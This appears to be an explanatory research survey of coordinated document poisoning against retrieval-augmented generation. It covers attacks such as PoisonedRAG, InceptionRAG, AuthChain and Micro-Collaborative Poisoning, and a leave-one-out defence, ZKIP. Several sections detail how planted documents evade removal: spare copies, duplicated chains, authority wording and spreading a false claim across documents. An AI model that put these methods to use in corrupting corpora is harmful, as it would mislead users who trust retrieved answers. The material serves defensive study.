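# Coordinated document poisoning in retrieval-augmented generation, and why removing one document at a time fails

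## How retrieval systems answer questions and how their documents are poisoned

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a language model. A search program first fetches relevant documents from a collection called the corpus, and the model then writes an answer with those documents in its input. AI search engines, customer-support assistants and chatbots for a company's internal files commonly work this way. A language model on its own has only what it learned in training, which goes out of date, and it sometimes invents facts. RAG lets an operator correct or extend the system's knowledge by editing the corpus, without retraining the model.

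Many corpora include text from public websites, wikis and user uploads, so anyone who can write to those sources can plant a false document there. Document poisoning (also called "corpus poisoning" or "knowledge poisoning") means planting documents to make a retrieval system give a false answer. In a coordinated attack, several planted documents support the same false answer.

### From question to answer

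A RAG system consists of a corpus, a retriever and a generator. Research corpora are large. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which began this line of work, used three public corpora with 2.7 million, 5.2 million and 8.8 million texts. Each text is usually a short passage rather than a whole article. One of the paper's experiments used English Wikipedia cut into 21 million pieces of 100 words. "Document" below means such a passage.

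The retriever scores every document by how closely it matches the question. A dense retriever, the kind used in most of the experiments below, uses a neural network to turn the question and each document into lists of numbers called embeddings. The score is the similarity of the two lists, usually their dot product or the cosine of the angle between them. Older retrievers such as BM25 count the words that the question and document share, giving rare words more weight. Both kinds pass on the k documents with the highest scores, called the retrieved set, where k is often five.

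The generator is the language model, which receives the question, the retrieved set and the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and writes the answer. No step in this basic design checks whether a document is true. The score measures closeness to the question, and a false passage about who runs OpenAI can be just as close to "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" as a true one.

Retrieved documents can contradict each other or what the generator learned in training, so the generator does not simply copy what it reads. According to *One Shot Dominance* (2025), models favour answers that several retrieved documents repeat, and also answers that agree with what they learned in training. Favouring repeated answers helps against a single bad document, but an attacker can exploit it by planting several documents that give the same answer.

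Some questions need more than one document. To answer "In which city was the author of *Frankenstein* born?", a model may have to combine one document that says Mary Shelley wrote *Frankenstein* with another that says Mary Shelley was born in London. This is called a multi-hop question, where each hop is a step from one fact to the next. Most results in this field are based on three question sets. HotpotQA contains multi-hop questions, Natural Questions mostly covers single facts found in Wikipedia, and MS MARCO draws on web search.

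### What the attacker can and cannot do

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) describes who controls what in a typical deployment. The deployer chooses the retriever, the generator and the system prompt. Editors, web indexers, third parties and colleagues add text to the corpus, and the deployer does not fully control them. A defender can filter or rewrite retrieved documents and check the final answer, but cannot vet every addition to the corpus and does not know in advance which documents an attacker planted.

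The attacker picks a question and a target answer, which is the false answer that the system should give. To get that answer, the attacker can add a small number of documents to the corpus. The attacker cannot change the model's weights, the users' questions or the prompts, as *RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) states explicitly, and cannot alter or delete honest documents, as *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) specifies. The attacker can get text into the corpus by editing Wikipedia, publishing a fake news story, creating a website that a crawler will index or, as an insider, writing a page on a company wiki. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, which they describe as conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

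Because of these limits, the honest documents are still in the corpus after the attack. The planted documents have either pushed them below rank k or outweighed them in the retrieved set, so a defender who finds and removes the planted documents can recover the honest evidence.

Papers differ on what the attacker knows and can do. Zou and colleagues assume the attacker cannot see the corpus or access the generator, and they test their attack both with and without access to the retriever's parameters. The InceptionRAG attacker can send questions to the system and read its answers. Other attacks assume the attacker knows the correct answer, which is seldom hard to find. Most of these differences affect how easily planted documents reach the retrieved set, so a defence that works after retrieval should assume they are already there.

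*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) sorts thirteen poisoning attacks by aim. Some force a chosen answer, some make the system refuse to answer, and some cause refusals only when a trigger phrase appears in the question. Only the first kind is relevant here. Planted text can also contain instructions to the model instead of false facts, but that is prompt injection, a separate problem with its own defences.

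### Being retrieved and changing the answer

For a planted document to work, the retriever must rank it among the top k for the attacked question, and the generator must then give the target answer. Zou and colleagues call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. Later work keeps both conditions. For example, *ToxicRAG* (2026) requires that the system retrieve the poisoned content and that the model adopt its claim.

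A planted document can meet one condition and fail the other. In one comparison on Natural Questions, Zou and colleagues planted texts designed only to rank highly. These filled the retrieved set, but the system gave the target answer to only 3% of the questions. Persuasive false passages with nothing added to raise their rank took up about half of the retrieved set and succeeded on 69%. Documents built to meet both conditions succeeded on 97%. On HotpotQA, the same kind of false passage, again with nothing added, took nearly every place and succeeded on all the questions. A fluent false passage on the right subject may rank well enough by itself, so a defender cannot count on planted documents to show signs of tampering with the ranking.

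Zou and colleagues use a strict version of the generation condition, in which each planted document should make the model give the target answer when it is the only document in the input. They reason that such a document will probably also work alongside other documents. An attack does not have to be built this way, because a group of documents can satisfy the generation condition together even if none of them satisfies it alone.

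### PoisonedRAG and what followed

Zou and colleagues posted the PoisonedRAG paper in February 2024 and published it at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. They describe it as the first knowledge corruption attack on RAG. From each of three question sets, they took 100 questions with short factual answers, chose a wrong answer for each, and planted five documents per question. One of their examples is a passage reporting that Tim Cook has left Apple to run OpenAI.

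They measured the attack success rate, the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the target answer. With Google's PaLM 2 as the generator and an attacker who had no access to the retriever, the rate was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO. It was at least 88% for all eight models they tried in this setting.

Those figures come from tests in which the attacker planted five documents and the retriever returned five. Planted documents made up 96% of the retrieved set on Natural Questions, 100% on HotpotQA and 89% on MS MARCO, so the model rarely had much clean evidence to weigh against them. When Zou and colleagues had the retriever return more than five documents, more clean ones entered the set and the attack's success rate fell.

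Later measurements fit that reading, though the success rate depends heavily on the model. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the attack's five texts against undefended systems that retrieved ten documents. Depending on the question set, the attack succeeded 23% to 40% of the time with GPT-4o as the generator and 77% to 87% of the time with the older Llama-2-13B.

Zhang and colleagues instead varied the corpus in their benchmark. They expanded the Natural Questions corpus with many more texts containing the correct answer. PoisonedRAG's success rate dropped from 62% to 11% with a medium number of added texts, and to 3% with a large number. Much of the drop came at the retrieval stage, where correct texts displaced planted ones.

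Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, had already objected that PoisonedRAG works only when planted texts outnumber correct ones in the retrieved set. They also found that for most of 50 Natural Questions queries, fewer than three of the top five documents an ordinary system retrieved were relevant. Five planted documents would easily outnumber these. By the same logic, a corpus that covers each fact only once or twice, as a company wiki might, is more exposed than one with many independent accounts.

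Later attacks went in two directions. One was to plant only a single document, which takes the attacker less work and is harder to notice. *One Shot Dominance* uses a document that covers every element of the question, and its attack succeeded on average 87.0% of the time on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions across six models. PoisonedRAG's documents are much less effective when planted alone. In *Logic Hijacking of RAG*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted one of them per question against Llama-3.1-8B and recorded success rates of 34% on Natural Questions, 33% on HotpotQA and 14% on MS MARCO. Their own single-document attack reached 82%, 82% and 40%, respectively.

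The other line of work spreads the false claim across more than one document. *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026) divides it among five plausible documents that each support it slightly, and the InceptionRAG attack splits it between two documents, neither of which states the target answer.

### Counting a success

Success rates from different papers are not always comparable, because the papers count successes differently. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the target answer appeared anywhere in the system's output. They checked this rule against human judgement on Natural Questions and found similar rates. For PaLM 2, the rate was 97% by the rule and 98% by human judgement. For GPT-4, it was 97% by the rule and 92% by human judgement.

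The string-match rule is less reliable when there are fewer poisoned passages per question. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, planted one passage per question for 100 HotpotQA questions. Sixty answers contained the target string, but a second language model acting as judge found that only 35 endorsed it and another nine were unclear. A string match also counts answers that mention the false claim only to reject it.

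The target string can appear in answers without an attack. In the same experiments, the system gave 100 answers from clean documents, and adding a cautionary instruction to the prompt reduced the number containing the string by a net 13, so at least 13 had contained it before the instruction was added. A success rate therefore needs to be reported with the rule used to count successes and the rate on the same questions before the attack.

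### The influence of particular documents

The attack success rate summarizes results across many questions, so it doesn't show which documents produced a particular false answer. To measure that, consider one question, a target answer and the set R of retrieved documents. For any subset S of R, let v(S) be the probability that the model gives the target answer when it is given only the documents in S.

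So v(R) is the chance that the system gives the false answer when it runs normally, and v(∅) is the chance that the model gives it from memory, with no documents. The average of v(R) over the attacked questions is the expected attack success rate. If P is the set of planted documents in R, a successful attack has a high v(R) and a low v(R∖P), where R∖P is R without P. The second condition matters because if the model would give the false answer without the planted documents, the attack didn't cause it.

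A defender can estimate v(S) by running the model repeatedly on S and counting target answers. If the system always gives the same output for the same input, v(S) is either 0 or 1. When a defender removes a document from the set, the others should keep their order and nothing should replace it, as in Dahal and Xiong's removal experiments. If the retriever filled the gap with the next document in the ranking, the added document, rather than the removal, might change the answer.

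Two simple tests follow directly from v:

- **Single-removal test** (also called leave-one-out): remove one document d, answer again, and see whether the answer changes, which compares v(R) with v(R∖{d}).
- **Single-document test**: show the model one document d alone and see whether it gives the target answer, which measures v({d}).

Both tests require few runs of the model. With k documents, the first takes k + 1 runs, counting the original answer, and the second takes k. But both tests consider each document separately, and a false answer may depend on a group of documents. It may persist when any one of them is removed, or it may appear only when several are combined. How can a defender detect, remove or withstand a false answer that depends on a group?

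## Ways in which poisoned documents support each other

Poisoned documents can combine to produce a false answer in several ways. The way they combine determines how many a defender has to remove to stop the false answer. The example below is invented and recurs in later sections.

A user asks, "In which country was the designer of the Halden Bridge born?" The system retrieves five documents:

- a1 and a2 falsely name Karl Voss as the designer.
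- b1 and b2 state that Karl Voss was born in Denmark.
- c names the true designer, who was born in Norway.

An attacker planted the a and b documents to make the system answer "Denmark". Suppose the model gives that answer if and only if its input includes at least one a document and at least one b document. Including c makes no difference. Then v({a1, b1}) = 1 and v({a1, a2, c}) = 0.

A minimal sufficient set is a set of documents that produces the target answer and would stop producing it if any member were missing. The example has four: {a1, b1}, {a1, b2}, {a2, b1} and {a2, b2}. The full retrieved set also produces "Denmark", but it isn't minimal, because it would still produce that answer without a2.

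A minimal removal set is a set of documents whose removal stops the target answer, with no document removed unnecessarily. The minimal removal sets here are {a1, a2} and {b1, b2}. Removing the first leaves no document that connects Voss to the bridge, and removing the second leaves none that gives his birthplace. Removing a1 and b1 doesn't stop the answer, because a2 and b2 are still enough to support it. In general, a removal works only if it includes at least one document from every minimal sufficient set.

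With real models, v(S) often lies between 0 and 1, so a defender has to choose a cut-off, such as counting a set as sufficient if it produces the target answer at least half the time.

### Four forms of support

In redundant support, each planted document is enough by itself to produce the false answer. The attacker in the example could have written four documents that each call Karl Voss the Danish-born designer of the Halden Bridge. A defender would then have to remove all four.

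In chained support, each document supplies one step, and the target answer follows only from all the steps together. The support would be chained if the attacker had planted only a1 and b1. Someone who read b1 alone would find a remark about the birthplace of a man with no apparent connection to the question. But {a1, b1} would be the only minimal sufficient set, so removing either document would end the attack. Removing one document can therefore stop an attack even when each document is harmless in isolation.

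The Halden Bridge example as given is a duplicated chain, in which each step appears in at least two documents. No planted document produces the answer alone, and removing any one of them does not change the answer.

In the remaining form, each planted document contains a weak hint, and the model adopts the target answer once its context includes some number t of the m planted documents. One document might mention plans for the bridge in a Copenhagen archive, and another might mention a prize that its designer won from a Danish engineering society. Several such hints together might settle a question that none of them settles alone.

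The table compares the four forms for a group of four planted documents. In the general formulas, m is the number of planted documents.

| Form | Minimal sufficient sets with four documents | Number of such sets in general | Fewest removals that stop the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant support | {d1}, {d2}, {d3}, {d4} | m | m (here 4) |
| Chained support | {d1, d2, d3, d4} | 1 | 1 |
| Duplicated chain | {a1, b1}, {a1, b2}, {a2, b1}, {a2, b2} | the product of the numbers of copies of each step | the number of copies of the least-copied step (here 2) |
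| Weak hints, t = 3 | {d1, d2, d3}, {d1, d2, d4}, {d1, d3, d4}, {d2, d3, d4} | m! / (t! (m − t)!) | m − t + 1 (here 2) |

Redundant support and chained support are the two extremes of the weak-hints form, with t = 1 and t = m. A duplicated chain doesn't fit on that scale because it depends on which documents are present as well as how many. For example, a1 and b1 are enough together, but a1 and a2 are not.

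The table also assumes that adding a document never stops the system from giving the target answer, but in practice honest documents can outweigh planted ones. A real group of planted documents can mix the forms.

### Redundant support

PoisonedRAG aims for redundant support, since each of its documents is meant to work alone. Dahal and Xiong tested this by planting five PoisonedRAG passages for each of 100 Natural Questions items. Llama-3-8B's answers contained the target for 92 of the items. They then kept one planted passage at a time, and in 91 of those 92 cases at least one passage was enough by itself. The figure was 96 out of 96 on HotpotQA and 95 out of 95 with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B.

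This is good evidence that the passages did not need each other. It does not quite show full redundancy, which would require every passage in the group to suffice alone, not just one.

Whether a poisoned passage is enough to produce the target answer also depends on what else the system retrieves. When Dahal and Xiong planted only one passage per question, leaving more room for clean text, the number of answers containing the target fell from 92 to 64 on Natural Questions and from 96 to 60 on HotpotQA. Extra copies can therefore help the attack by acting as spares and by leaving less room for clean documents.

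In other systems, extra poisoned documents barely raise the attack's success rate and serve mainly as backups. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested systems that search for sources and write up their conclusions. Without planted documents, none of the six configurations reached the false conclusion. With one misleading document, they adopted it in 54.7% of cases on average, compared with 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. One document was enough to produce most of the effect, so a defender who removed one of five would still face four others that could mislead the system.

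Copies may also influence a model simply by repeating a claim. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave models one table attributed to a government source and two identical, conflicting tables attributed to the same social media account. The second copy added no new source, yet every model tested shifted towards the repeated information. Instructing the models not to let repetition influence them reduced the effect. An attacker may therefore benefit from repeating a claim without inventing independent sources for it.

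Redundant documents need not look alike. In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) built groups of documents that differ in style and in the reasons they offer, though each one leads to the target answer when read alone. One document in each group also casts doubt on the kind of evidence that favours the correct answer, without naming that answer, and then reports a later check that supports the false one. In the Halden Bridge case, such a document might suggest that older records confuse two bridges and that a recent review credits the Danish-born Voss.

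Chen and colleagues compared groups that included a doubting document with groups of the same size in which every document supported the target directly. The doubting document raised the attack's success rate by 6.4 to 7.3 percentage points, averaged over several models and defences. Variety mattered most against defences that look for clusters of similar documents. Against one of these, TrustRAG, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 2.3% of HotpotQA questions, while the varied groups succeeded on 29.0%. The documents in a varied group still provide redundant support, though, so a defender has to remove all of them.

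### Chains across documents

InceptionRAG, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the CCS 2026 security conference, splits the false claim between two documents. In their example, the question is which country won the 2018 World Cup, and the target answer is Argentina. One planted document states that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic Games. The other states that the same team won those games and the 2018 World Cup. Neither document states that Argentina won the World Cup, but a model that reads both can infer it.

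Zhang and colleagues planted two such documents per question in a system that retrieved ten, so clean documents outnumbered planted ones by four to one. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the generator, the attack succeeded on 88.0% of Natural Questions items, 90.3% of HotpotQA items and 83.3% of MS MARCO items. Under the same conditions, an attack using two PoisonedRAG documents succeeded on 32.3%, 76.2% and 51.3%, respectively.

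The chain explains only part of this success. The planted documents also carried added wording that presented their claims as authoritative and pushed the model to connect them. Zhang and colleagues measured success without that wording, and also with a single version of it for all questions:

| Version of the attack, with Gemini 2.0 Flash | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
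| Chain without added wording | 42.0% | 66.0% | 40.0% |
| Same added wording for every question | 50.0% | 65.0% | 22.0% |
| Added wording adapted to each question | 88.0% | 90.3% | 83.3% |

A fixed wording helped on Natural Questions, made almost no difference on HotpotQA and did worse than the bare chain on MS MARCO. Most of the gain came from adapting the wording, for which the attacker could send the target system up to 25 queries per question. The headline figures therefore apply to an attacker who can test each attack on the target system beforehand. The rates in the first two rows are a better guide to what an attacker without that access could achieve.

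It is also unclear how often the model follows the chain. The document about the Olympic Games contains the word "Argentina", and both planted documents include wording from the user's question, which helps the retriever find them. A model might answer "Argentina" from the Olympic document alone, without any inference, and the success rate does not distinguish such answers from those reached by following the chain.

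In a related experiment, Dahal and Xiong planted one passage that was meant to produce the target answer only in combination with an honest passage already in the corpus. To test whether the combination was needed, they checked the answer with both passages present, with each one missing, and with both missing. Out of 311 HotpotQA questions, 27 answers from Llama-3-8B contained the target, but only seven depended on both passages. In 17 cases the planted passage was enough alone. Llama-3.1-70B gave 18 answers containing the target, and none depended on the combination.

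This attack shows that documents designed to work as a chain may not do so. InceptionRAG is a different attack, so its documents may still work as a chain. To find out, a defender has to test the documents separately and together.

An honest document can also be a link in a false chain, which complicates removal. If a Danish engineer called Karl Voss existed, the attacker would need to plant only the claim that he designed the bridge, and an honest biography would supply the rest. Removing the biography would stop the false answer, but it would also delete a true document and leave the planted one in the corpus.

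It isn't yet clear that scale by itself makes models more vulnerable to chains. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable to InceptionRAG, which succeeded on Natural Questions 88.0% of the time with Gemini 2.0 Flash but only 46.0% with Llama-2-7B. They attribute the difference to reasoning ability, since smaller models often failed to connect the two documents. That is plausible, but these models differ in much more than size. Dahal and Xiong also found the opposite pattern, with seven combined cases for the 8-billion-parameter model and none for the 70-billion-parameter one.

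A chain works only if the retriever returns every link, but this was a minor obstacle in Zhang and colleagues' tests. Their default retriever returned both planted documents for every Natural Questions and HotpotQA item and for 95% of MS MARCO items. The two documents still depended on each other after retrieval, and the defence that Zhang and colleagues propose, HODOR, uses that dependence by having the model answer from each document separately.

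### A whole chain in one document

An attacker can avoid this dependence by writing the whole chain into one document. AuthChain, the attack in *One Shot Dominance*, does this and adds signs of authority, such as an institution's endorsement and a recent date. For the Halden Bridge, a single page would name Karl Voss as the designer, give his birthplace as Denmark and cite a heritage institute for both.

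The paper tested the evidence chain and the authority signals separately. Averaged over its six models, the chain without the authority signals succeeded on 72.5% of HotpotQA questions, 56.7% of MS MARCO questions and 61.8% of Natural Questions questions. The authority signals without the full chain succeeded on 77.3%, 58.0% and 55.2%. The complete attack did better than either on all three datasets, averaging about 78% to 87%. As with InceptionRAG, the logical structure accounted for only part of the attack's success.

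Authority signals mattered especially when honest documents were present. In a separate test on questions that GPT-3.5 could answer from memory, half of the documents gave the correct answer and half gave a false one. Adding authority signals to the false documents raised the attack's average success rate against three GPT models from 32.2% to 60.9%.

*ToxicRAG* also uses a single document, framed as a correction to established knowledge. The document acknowledges the old answer, describes invented events that supposedly overturned it, and cites several authorities for the new one. Success rates ranged from 61% to 91%, but the tests used small corpora, where planted documents had little competition. The Natural Questions corpus, for instance, had fewer than 130 clean passages.

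An AuthChain document is the simplest case for removal. The minimal sufficient set contains only that document, however many steps its argument has, so deleting it ends the attack. A defender can find it by looking at documents one at a time because it contains the complete false argument, whereas an InceptionRAG document contains only a piece of the argument. Removing one poisoned document still defeats either attack if the attacker planted no spares.

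### Chains with spare links

For a chain of poisoned documents to survive the removal of one, an attacker has to include copies of the documents in it. Zhang and colleagues tested adding more copies of the document that contains the target answer, more copies of the connecting document, and more complete pairs. Success generally rose in all three cases. On MS MARCO, increasing the copies of the target-answer document from one to five, with a single connecting document, raised the success rate from 84% to 97%. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, one pair already succeeded more than 90% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

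The rise to 97% shows that copies make a chain more persuasive, but this group duplicates only part of its chain. All five of its minimal sufficient sets contain the same connecting document, and removing that document leaves five statements about an event that nothing ties to the question. The equivalent in the Halden Bridge example would be planting a1 with five versions of b1. That group would be larger than the original four documents but easier to break.

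Adding complete pairs creates a true duplicated chain if the copies are interchangeable, as they are in the Halden Bridge example, where either a document works with either b document. If the pairs instead went through different people, such as Karl Voss in one and an invented Erik Lund in the other, the a document of one pair would not connect to the b document of the other, and there would be two minimal sufficient sets rather than four. A defender would still have to remove two documents, but could choose any one from each pair. Removing a1 and b2 would then stop the answer, whereas in the original example it leaves a2 and b1, which still make a complete pair.

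The experiments on larger groups measured how often the attack succeeded with the added documents in place, not how many removals it could withstand. Five copies of one step and five complete pairs might succeed about equally often but differ greatly in how easily a defender can break them.

### An accumulation of weak hints

Micro-Collaborative Poisoning, by Pereira and colleagues, is an attempt to build a group out of weak hints. Each group has five short documents with different rhetorical roles:

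- one selects details that make the false answer more plausible
- one connects the question to ideas associated with that answer
- one blurs the distinction between the false answer and the correct one
- one treats the false answer as background knowledge
- one states it briefly and neutrally

By default, only about a fifth of each document supports the false answer. The rest is ordinary material on the same subject.

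Pereira and colleagues ran the attack in 108 configurations, covering every combination of two question sets, three retrievers, three values of k, three database arrangements and two generators. They used linear regression to estimate the average effect of each factor. Retrieving five documents instead of two raised the attack success rate by 7.6 percentage points and the chance that at least one planted document was retrieved by 14.1 points.

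Adding a second database, a clean copy of the first, lowered attack success by 8.4 points, while poisoning both databases instead of one raised it by 11.0 points. Together, these estimates put attack success only 2.6 points higher in a system with two poisoned databases than in a system whose only database is poisoned. Poisoning the second database therefore raised attack success mostly by removing the protection that the clean copy had provided.

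Pereira and colleagues conclude that the attack works by accumulating weak signals. They compared it with the more direct attack in an earlier study from the same group, *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026). The choice of retriever mattered most for the direct attack, whereas the number of retrieved documents (k) and the state of the databases mattered more for the distributed one. That fits their explanation, but a single document could also account for it. At least one of the five documents states the false answer outright, and a larger k makes the system more likely to retrieve that document. If it can produce the answer alone, the other four may contribute little.

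Testing subsets of the group would distinguish the two explanations. Five documents have only 32 subsets, including the empty one, so a defender could estimate v(S) for every subset on a sample of questions. If the hints accumulate, v(S) should be low for single documents and rise as more are added, regardless of which ones.

An average success rate over many questions cannot show whether poisoned passages support each other. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) planted one, three or five passages in a system that retrieves from a graph of building rules. Between one passage and five, the attack's success rate rose from 16.0% to 21.8% in one part of the test and from 10.7% to 26.7% in the other. Some questions may have needed several passages before the answer changed, or each added passage may have been another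 chance to plant one that was enough alone.

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gives more direct evidence for a threshold. It measured how many documents it takes to reverse a model's yes-or-no answer. With only one or two documents, Llama-3.1-70B's answer began to change only when they offered distinct evidence. With more documents, paraphrases of the same evidence became effective, as if repetition counted as agreement. When every document contradicted what the model had learned in training, one Gemini 2.5 model changed its answer 63.7% of the time for distinct documents and 75.6% of the time for paraphrases. The number t therefore varies even for a single model, depending on how the documents relate to each other and whether they contradict what the model learned in training.

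Pereira and colleagues also measured how visible the poison was in each document, using a score they call the Document Poisoning Alignment Rate. Every sentence receives between 0 and 100 points. Stating the target answer earns 45 points, and up to 35 more if the sentence also contains key terms from the question. Instructions to the model, claims of authority, repeated keywords and a position just after a suspicious sentence earn smaller amounts. A sentence with at least 70 points counts as poisoned. The score for the whole document is

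Δ = 0.45 × (percentage of poisoned sentences) + 0.35 × (average sentence score) + 0.20 × (highest sentence score),

and a document that scores below 30 counts as normal. By this measure, most of the material from Micro-Collaborative Poisoning was normal, while the direct attack produced far more that was openly poisoned.

A document with a normal score can still state the false answer outright, because the score measures how much of the document is openly devoted to that answer. For example, a six-sentence document might have one sentence that states the target answer along with all the key terms from the question. That sentence scores 80, the next one scores 20 for following it, and the other four score 0. The document's total is 7.5 + 5.8 + 16.0 = 29.3, just inside the normal range, yet that single sentence may be enough to change the model's answer. Computing the score also requires knowing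 both the correct answer and the target answer, so it is useful for studying attacks but not for detecting them in a live system.

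## Removing one document at a time: the procedure and where it fails

The single-removal test suits a defender who doesn't know the target answer or which documents an attacker planted. It uses only the model's answers, so it works with any model whose output the defender can read.

Researchers who study why models give particular answers already used this measurement. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) defines a passage's influence as the drop in the log-probability of the model's original answer when that passage is removed.

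### How the ZKIP filter works

Kumar and colleagues turned the test into a defence. Their system, RAGuard, has two layers. The first is a retriever trained to rank poisoned documents lower, and the second is a filter called the Zero-Knowledge Inference Patch (ZKIP), which checks the documents that the retriever returns:

1. The model answers the question from all k documents, which gives the reference answer.
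2. The model answers k more times, each time with a different document left out.
3. ZKIP gives each document a score that depends on how the answer changed without it.
4. ZKIP removes the document with the highest score, and the user gets the answer based on the rest.

The score has two parts. For the first, a small embedding model turns the reference answer and the answer without document i into vectors, and s_i is the cosine similarity between them. A value near 1 means that leaving the document out hardly changed the answer. The second part uses entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its output. ΔH_i is the entropy with all the documents minus the entropy without document i, so it is positive when the model becomes more certain without that document. The combined score is

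A_i = (1 − s_i) + λ[ΔH_i]+

where [ΔH_i]+ equals ΔH_i when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The weight λ was 0.5 in the experiments. Suppose that leaving out one document changes the answer enough to give a similarity of 0.3 and lowers the entropy by 0.4. Its score is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.9. A document whose absence only rewords the answer might score 0.05.

Kumar and colleagues look for a document whose removal makes the model more stable or less uncertain, not for the document that mattered most, because a correct document can matter as much as a poisoned one. But only the entropy term reflects that difference. The similarity term rises whenever the answer changes, whether the removed document was false or the only source of the correct answer. Kumar and colleagues had not finished the experiment that would separate the two terms, so it is unclear how much the entropy term contributes.

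The entropy estimate may also be a poor guide to certainty. ZKIP normalises the probabilities of the tokens in the answer and computes the entropy of the result. If this means rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1, an answer of four tokens with a probability of 0.99 each gets the same entropy as one with four at 0.5 each. A longer answer would also tend to look more uncertain simply because it is longer.

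The paper is also inconsistent about when ZKIP removes a document. In the main experiments, ZKIP removes the highest-scoring document, but a diagram of the procedure includes a threshold that the score must exceed before removal. Without a threshold, ZKIP removes a document from every retrieved set, including clean ones.

### Results against single poisoned documents

Kumar and colleagues tested ZKIP on 1,000 Natural Questions items, with five retrieved documents per question and GPT-4o-mini as the generator. They had a language model poison correct documents by adding invented facts, reversing key facts or inserting faulty reasoning. At most one of the five documents per question was poisoned.

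They counted an attack as successful if the poisoned document ranked above the correct one and misled the generator. They computed the success rate only over attackable questions, those for which the retriever returned a poisoned document. There were between 33 and 190 of these, depending on how much of the data was poisoned. The table gives the results for the two poisoning levels at which they tested ZKIP. The counts of successful attacks are calculated from the published rates.

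| Poisoning level and retriever | Attackable questions | Success rate without ZKIP | Successful attacks | Success rate with ZKIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, ordinary retriever | 69 | 0.101 | 7 | 0.000 |
| 10%, trained against poison | 69 | 0.072 | 5 | 0.000 |
| 30%, ordinary retriever | 190 | 0.053 | 10 | 0.000 |
| 30%, trained against poison | 190 | 0.068 | 13 | 0.000 |

ZKIP stopped all 35 attacks that had succeeded against the undefended system across the four conditions, but with so few cases, the attack's true success rate against ZKIP could still be above zero. The attack was also weak, misleading the undefended system on at most about a tenth of attackable questions, compared with PoisonedRAG's 97% on Natural Questions. Kumar and colleagues had not yet tested ZKIP against PoisonedRAG.

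ZKIP runs the model six times per question with five documents, and eleven times with ten. An operator with a local model can save time by processing the runs together, but an outside model that charges per call will charge for every run.

Kumar and colleagues report encouraging results for the case they tested, in which one poisoned document causes the false answer. They describe ZKIP as "structurally blind" to several poisoned documents that contain the same false claim, because removing any one of them leaves the answer unchanged. They published a protocol for testing the filter on groups of two to four poisoned documents but left the results to future work, and none appear to have been published.

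### Two tests on three kinds of group

The table shows whether adding the single-document test, in which the model sees one document alone, would solve the problem. It lists the results of both tests for three versions of the Halden Bridge attack. The single-removal score is v(R) − v(R∖{d}), and the single-document score is v({d}). The retrieved set includes the honest document c each time.

| Planted documents | Support | Single-removal score of each | Single-document score of each |
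|---|---|---|---|
| Four that each call Karl Voss the Danish-born designer | Redundant | 0 | 1 |
| a1 and b1 | Chained | 1 | 0 |
| a1, a2, b1 and b2 | Duplicated chain | 0 | 0 |

Together, the two tests catch redundant support and a simple chain, but they miss the duplicated chain. Its four documents get the same scores as c, which contributes nothing to the false answer. A defender who ran both tests would run the model eleven times and learn nothing about which of the five documents to distrust.

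Minimal sufficient sets explain these scores. If extra documents never weaken the attack, removing a document stops the target answer only if it belongs to every minimal sufficient set. The simple chain has one such set, {a1, b1}, so both documents score 1. The duplicated chain has four, and no document is in all of them, so removing any one document doesn't stop the target answer. The single-document test gives a document a 1 only when it is sufficient by itself.

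A large group of documents isn't necessarily hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues' group has five copies of the answer document but only one connecting document, which the single-removal test would flag.

### One spare document is enough

If any t of the m planted documents are enough to produce the target answer, removing one document changes the answer only when the remaining m − 1 are fewer than t. The attack needs at least t documents to work, so this happens only when m = t. An attacker can therefore defeat the test by planting one document more than the minimum, whatever that minimum is.

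Here m counts the planted documents that the retriever returns, which may be fewer than the attacker planted. Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, planted three passages per question and had the system retrieve five. The system retrieved at least one planted passage for 94.1% of the attacked questions and all three for 52.9%. These passages skipped the first stage of retrieval, which normally narrows the corpus to 50 candidates. When the passages had to pass that stage too, the system retrieved all three for 19.9% of questions.

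Li and colleagues also measured how much each additional passage matters. They kept the question and the clean documents fixed and varied only the number of poisoned passages, using 510 to 530 questions in each of four runs. The share of questions on which the system gave the target answer was:

- 6.4% with no poisoned passages
- 48.4% with one
- 54.3% with two
- 57.8% with three

Removing one poisoned passage from a group of three therefore lowers the success rate by only 3.5 percentage points. Removing a second lowers it by another 5.9 points, and removing the last lowers it by another 42.0, which is most of the total drop.

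The figures also suggest that the passages tend to work on the same questions. If each passage had an independent chance of misleading the model, adding a second would have raised the success rate to about 72%, but it rose only to 54.3%. Apparently one passage was enough for some questions and even three were not enough for many others, which fits redundant support.

Honest text can be redundant too. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied questions about long PDF files in which a chart's figures, for example, might appear again in the text. They covered the place that the benchmark lists as the source of the answer and asked the question again. When the same fact appeared elsewhere in the input, 76% to 94% of previously correct answers stayed correct, depending on the model. When they covered every known copy, only 20% to 53% did. For 41% to 56% of the correct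 answers, covering the listed source left the answer correct but covering every known copy made it wrong. Each of the four models had only 25 to 32 correct answers to test, so the percentages are rough, but the effect was large in all four.

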